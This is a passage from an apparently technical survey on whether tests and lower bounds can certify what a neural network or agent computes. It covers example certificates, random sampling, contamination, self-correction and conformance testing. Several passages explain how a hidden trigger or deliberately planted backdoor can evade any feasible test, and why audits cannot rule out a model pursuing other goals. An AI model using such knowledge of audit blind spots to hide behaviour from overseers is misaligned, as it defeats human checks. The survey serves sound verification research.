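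The recovered model also may not be what the agent "believes". If the agent is competent, the procedure returns the true probabilities within the stated error. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. This could help an overseer find an agent's mistaken expectations, but it assumes that the agent has a model and follows it.

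### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem does not apply to *myopic* agents, whose goals depend only on the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal for every possible immediate goal, its policy places no limit on any single transition probability, so no other procedure could recover these probabilities from the policy.

The agent only has to know which action is best for each goal. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, choosing the first lever shows that it is at least as good as the second, but doesn't reveal either probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any observed policy is compatible with any value of *p*.

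The policy can still carry some information. An observer who initially considers all worlds equally likely learns from each choice that the chosen action is probably better than the others, as in the calculation by Harwood and colleagues.

### How far language-model agents meet the premises

Language-model agents that browse websites or write software only partly meet these conditions. They see only a small part of the systems they act on, websites change, and there are too many possible states to list. Their performance is also uneven, while the theorem requires the same failure rate on every goal, or at least on every goal the procedure uses.

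*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deterministic agent that acts only on the goal and the current state cannot maintain a uniform failure rate at unlimited depth unless it is optimal. Small losses add up. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 sub-goals has only 37% of the best chance overall. This result is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it limits how much depth anyone can assume.

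Nayebi requires only a low average failure rate over the either-or goals. This bounds the average error over all transitions, but the bound never falls below the average failure rate, however deep the goals are.

Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions. They tested this in a maze with 625 cells, using agents that planned with an incomplete model. The agents found nearly optimal routes to a key and a door when both lay on certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when their targets lay on uncertified ones. The method requires the true probability of each transition, so it can only check whether an agent's choices fit facts that are already known.

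*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theorem to agents that follow language instructions, such as picking up a block. These agents need only a partial model, which covers the actions that can succeed in a given situation. In tasks with a robot arm, the researchers used language models to select feasible actions and predict their results. Searching with this partial model involved fewer branches and earned higher rewards than searching with a full model. This is evidence that language models can serve as partial world models, but the experiments did not examine whether a tester can recover such a model from an agent's choices.

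An auditor would also have to establish the agent's failure rate, which is defined relative to the best possible policy. For the robot at the door, the best possible chance of success depends on the probability the auditor wants to find. The auditor could measure the robot's success rate by letting it push the door many times, but counting how often the door opens would give that probability directly. The procedure is useful mainly when the auditor has measured an agent's competence on some goals and has reason to expect the same competence on others.

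## Whether tests can show that a network computes the task

Every certificate starts from the premise that the network computes the task. A tester can check this only by running the network on inputs, and there are about 10^30 inputs of 100 bits, too many to try them all. How much a finite number of correct answers shows depends on which other functions the network might be computing.

### Example certificates

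Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study how many answers must be checked to show that a network computes the task. An *example certificate* is a set of labelled inputs that rules out every function in a given class except the intended one. If the class contains every function of *n* bits, the set must include all 2^*n* inputs, because for each input some function in the class differs from the intended one only there. If the class contains only the parities of subsets of the bits, *n* inputs are enough, because the strings with a single 1 show which bits are in the subset.

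One of their examples shows how sharply the number can change when larger circuits are allowed. The function outputs 1 if exactly one of its *n* input bits is 1, or if all of them are. Two threshold gates can compute it, each outputting 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. If the class contains circuits with at most two such gates, the smallest example certificate for 30 bits consists of the 497 inputs with 0, 1, 2, 29 or 30 ones. If it contains circuits with up to three, the certificate must include all 2^30 inputs, about 1.07 billion.

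The proof covers every function that a threshold circuit of depth two or more computes. For any *t* input bits and any of their 2^*t* possible patterns, one extra gate can detect the pattern. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, it checks whether *x*1 − *x*2 + *x*3 is at least 2. If this gate feeds the output gate with a large enough weight, it forces a fixed answer whenever the pattern appears and changes nothing otherwise. One of the two fixed answers is wrong on at least half of the inputs with that pattern.

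Each pattern therefore gives a faulty circuit with one extra gate and no extra depth. No two of these circuits err on the same input, because each input has only one pattern in the chosen bits. Each test can expose at most one faulty circuit, so at least one will pass any set of fewer than 2^*t* tests.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same bound for transformers. The larger class needs just one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers per position, an increase in width of less than 1% of GPT-2 small's. The theorem assumes that each head averages over the highest-scoring positions and that there is no causal masking, so it does not directly cover commercial models. But these models have far more spare capacity than one head, and softmax attention can approximate this averaging very closely.

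Even if the network may err on a number of inputs that grows only polynomially in *n*, the example certificate is still exponentially large. If it may err on a fixed share of all inputs, a polynomial number of well-chosen tests is enough for these classes, but for 100-bit inputs, a share of 0.1% still allows about 10^27 errors.

### Trained networks that passed long tests

Training might never produce such faulty networks. To see what it does produce, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers, with four layers and about 205,000 weights, to accept or reject a proposed sum of two numbers. During training, the networks also had to predict the correct sum and the carries, which encouraged them to learn the usual method.

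The researchers accepted a network only when it made no errors on two fixed checks. For ten-bit numbers, each check contained 20,000 pairs of numbers, and each pair appeared with its correct sum and with every version of that sum that had one wrong bit. The two checks together had 480,000 questions. The researchers then tested 150 accepted networks for each number length on pairs held out of training.

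| Bits per number | Held-out questions | Networks that erred | Median errors in those networks | Fewest questions that expose them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

The ten faulty networks for ten-bit numbers all erred on different held-out questions, like the circuits in the proof. Ten well-chosen questions would expose them, but a tester would not know which questions to choose. A tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 questions to have a 95% chance of catching all ten networks.

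That figure is so high mainly because one network made a single error, and a tester must try 95% of the pool to have a 95% chance of finding one particular question. Finding an error in a network that made five takes about 1.4 million questions. Guessing where errors are likely helps somewhat. Correct sums and sums with an error in one of the top three bits made up a third of the ten-bit questions and contained 90% of the places where any network made an error. But for twelve-bit numbers, one faulty network made no errors on questions of this kind.

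These networks are still extremely accurate. Five errors in 3.1 million questions is fewer than two per million, so most users would say that such a network can check additions. The errors disqualify it only under a premise that requires it to be right on every input.

### What random samples establish

For a premise that allows some errors, a tester needs surprisingly few questions. Suppose a network errs on at least a share *e* of the inputs from some fixed distribution. The chance that it answers *m* independent random questions correctly is at most (1 − *e*)^*m*, which is less than exp(−*em*). To bring this chance down to *d*, the tester needs about

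ln(1/*d*) / *e* questions.

For *e* = *d* = 0.001, that is about 6,900 questions. If the network answers all of them correctly, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that the network's error rate is below 0.1%. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one mistake needs about 9,200 questions.

The number of questions needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, provided the tester draws the questions after the network is fixed. If the developer used the same questions to choose the network, the tester has to allow for every network that might have fitted them by luck. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a bound of this kind, which adds a term for the size of the network to ln(1/*d*). For 205,000 weights of 16 bits, a simple count of possible networks puts that term at about 2.3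 million, which raises the number of questions from 6,900 to about 2.3 billion.

Public benchmarks often end up in training data, which breaks this condition. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves that a tester whose questions may all be contaminated can estimate an error rate accurately only if a small set of inputs makes up most of the distribution. Otherwise, the tester can't distinguish a network that is right only on those questions from one that is right everywhere. Some real distributions are this concentrated. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 different words account for nearly 93% of the total, so a tester could learn a lot about a text-to-speech system from a word list of moderate length, even if the system's developer had the same list.

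Contamination is easier to avoid for the tasks in most lower bounds. A short program can generate random lists of 100 shuffles and compute the answers, and there are so many possible lists that a new one almost certainly did not appear in training.

Random samples can therefore support a certificate based on an average-case bound. For example, a single 12-head layer must err on at least 14% of random prompts that combine two lists of 2,000 facts, so 46 right answers in a row on such prompts rule out such a layer with 99.9% confidence.

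Tests cannot support an argument built on an exact bound. On a task that He and colleagues call *inherently serial*, no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size gets every input right, but a shallow network might still have an error rate too small for any feasible test to detect. Chen and colleagues' theorem about multi-layer decoders has the same weakness, because it guarantees only that the decoders it covers get at least one text wrong. Even if the theorem held for realistic text lengths, a high score would not show that a network had more than *L* layers' worth of depth.

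Tests can verify an exact premise when the inputs are few enough to try them all. The certificate for 8 bits of precision requires a network to compare every pair of 15-bit strings correctly, and a tester could run all 1.07 billion pairs.

### Program testing and self-correction

A tester can establish more about functions with certain kinds of structure. Around 1990, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed a way to test programs for such functions with few queries. Their best-known example is linear functions of bits, each of which computes the parity of a chosen subset of the input bits. For any such function, the parity of *x* ⊕ *y*, the bitwise XOR of two strings *x* and *y*, is the XOR of their parities.

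The tester picks *x* and *y* at random and checks whether the program's answers satisfy

*g*(*x* ⊕ *y*) = *g*(*x*) ⊕ *g*(*y*).

A program that computes a parity always passes the check. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) shows that a program that differs from every linear function on at least a small share *e* of inputs fails the check with probability at least proportional to *e*. The tester does not need to know any correct answers. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the general pattern, in which a function that violates the property as a whole also has many small violations, so random checks soon find one.

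A program that is right on most inputs can then be used to compute the right answer on all of them, which is called *self-correction*. Suppose a network computes the parity of 100 bits and errs on 1% of strings. To find the parity of a string *x*, we pick a random string *r*, run the network on *x* ⊕ *r* and on *r*, and take the XOR of the two answers. Each of these inputs on its own is uniformly random, so both answers are right at least 98% of the time, even if the network is always wrong about *x*. A majority vote over 11 such attempts is wrong less than once in 30 million times.

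About 690 correct answers to random questions show, with 99.9% confidence, that the network's error rate is below 1%. Self-correction then gives reliable answers on all 2^100 strings. The guarantee applies to the network together with the correction procedure, since the network alone may still be wrong on some strings. That is enough for some lower bounds. If the procedure uses little depth or memory, a worst-case bound on the combined system implies that the network must supply most of the required depth or memory.

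Disguising a list of shuffles with random insertions is also a form of self-correction. *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (2013) uses it to turn a circuit that does slightly better than chance at telling two possible products apart on random lists into one that always tells them apart. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, Lipton found a self-corrector for all functions that can be written as low-degree polynomials.

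Talwar uses self-correction to deal with contaminated tests. Suppose the tester has correct answers only for strings that the developer also has. A network could answer correctly on those strings and compute the parity of the wrong subset on all others. It would pass the labelled questions and almost always pass the linearity check. Self-correction exposes it because the corrected answer to a labelled string is computed from the network's answers to other, randomly chosen strings, where it uses the wrong subset. For *d*-bit strings, the number of labelled examples needed grows roughly in proportion to *d*.

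The same idea can help against behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that in some cases no efficient test can detect such behaviour in a network. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes still remove it by computing each answer from the network's answers to random questions. The method requires the true function to have a suitable structure, such as being close to linear or to a polynomial. Most tasks that people give language models have no known structure of this kind. For example, nobody knows how to replace a question about a contract with two random questions whose answers combine into the right one.

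### At least and at most

Even if tests proved that the network computes the task, a lower bound would show only that at least some computation takes place in the network, and would not rule out other computation.

Suppose a network tracks shuffled objects correctly, and someone adds a head that changes its answer when 20 chosen input bits match a pattern. The altered network differs from the original on fewer than one in a million random inputs, so it has a 99% chance of passing the same 6,900 tests. It still needs the memory and depth that tracking requires, so an average-case certificate is also sound for the altered network, but it doesn't rule out the extra behaviour.

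Overseers usually want assurance that something is absent, for example that a model is not also pursuing some other goal or has not kept information about a user. A proof that a model must remember a text does not rule out that it remembers other things, and a proof that some reasoning went through the written text does not rule out other reasoning inside the model.

### Limits on spare capacity

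One way to narrow the gap is to limit what else the network could be. For machines with finitely many states, Chow and Vasilevskii long ago independently found a complete solution. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) describes it. The tester starts with a specification, which is a machine known to be correct, and assumes that the tested machine has at most *k* more states than the specification. Each test consists of a string that leads to one of the specification's states, then any continuation of up to *k* + 1 symbols, then a string that helps tell states apart. If the assumption holds and the machine passes all these tests, it is correct on every input, whatever the length.

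A recurrent network with only two states, the fewest that parity requires, computes parity on strings of any length if it gets these five right: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11.

But each extra state roughly doubles the number of tests, and *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. The method takes about 6.4 billion tests for a network with five bits of memory and about 2.8 × 10^19 for one with six. The parity network that van Rossem and Saxe studied had 3,200 bits of memory.

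For transformers, the corresponding question is how long the test strings must be. If two networks of limited size agree on every string up to some length, they may have to agree on all longer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that if precision inside attention grows with the text, no algorithm can compute such a length in general, even for two-layer networks. Such a network can encode a polynomial equation so that it accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. If precision is fixed everywhere, the length can be computed, but it can be exponential in the size of the network.

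Henry and colleagues give explicit string lengths up to which testing is enough to show that two fixed-precision transformers without position encodings always agree. Later tokens cannot remove anything from the key-value cache, so as the two networks read the same text, the pair passes through a limited number of stages and never returns to an earlier one. If the networks agree on all strings up to a length that covers every stage, they also agree on all longer strings.

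This also makes random tests more useful. Suppose there are at most 100 stages, the text uses two letters, and such a transformer could compute the intended function. If the network errs on at most 0.1% of random strings of up to about 290 letters, it errs on less than 0.3% of random strings up to any greater length. But any general limit on the number of stages must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values a single number can take. A 16-bit format has up to 65,536 values, so the test strings would have to be far longer than 290 letters.

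### What training tends to produce

A tester could also assume that training favours some functions over others. Henry and colleagues model training as drawing random weights until a network fits all the examples. This favours functions that many settings of the weights compute, and simple functions usually have more of them. Under this assumption, the main term in the number of examples needed grows with the width of the trained network times the width of the smaller network that could do the task, instead of the square of the larger width. If the widths are 1,000 and 10, this makes the main term about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants.

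Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether its biases make example certificates smaller. In their experiments, 106 of the 150 networks for twelve-bit addition made no errors on the held-out questions, so training usually avoided the faulty functions. But 40 of the 44 faulty networks shared no errors with one another, which is close to the worst case. An assumption about ordinary training also does not protect against a developer who deliberately adds unwanted behaviour.

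### Adding an upper bound

A lower bound can support an "at most" conclusion if we also know how much of the resource the network has in total. Suppose a recurrent network has a state of exactly 1,000 bits and copies random strings of 990 bits without error. Just before it starts to write, it must use 990 bits of its state to store the string, which leaves at most 10 bits for anything unrelated, such as an earlier conversation. If the network gets 0.1% of the bits wrong, the entropy bound raises this limit to about 21 bits.

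This argument allows for errors, so a tester can support its premise by sampling. It does not restrict what the network works out from the string itself, because that requires no additional information. Upper bounds on silent computation, such as those for Gemma 3, partly limit this by capping the number of serial steps in a single pass.

The limit is informative only if the network has little more of the resource than the task requires. Large language models are far from meeting this condition, because their key-value caches can hold far more than the text itself.
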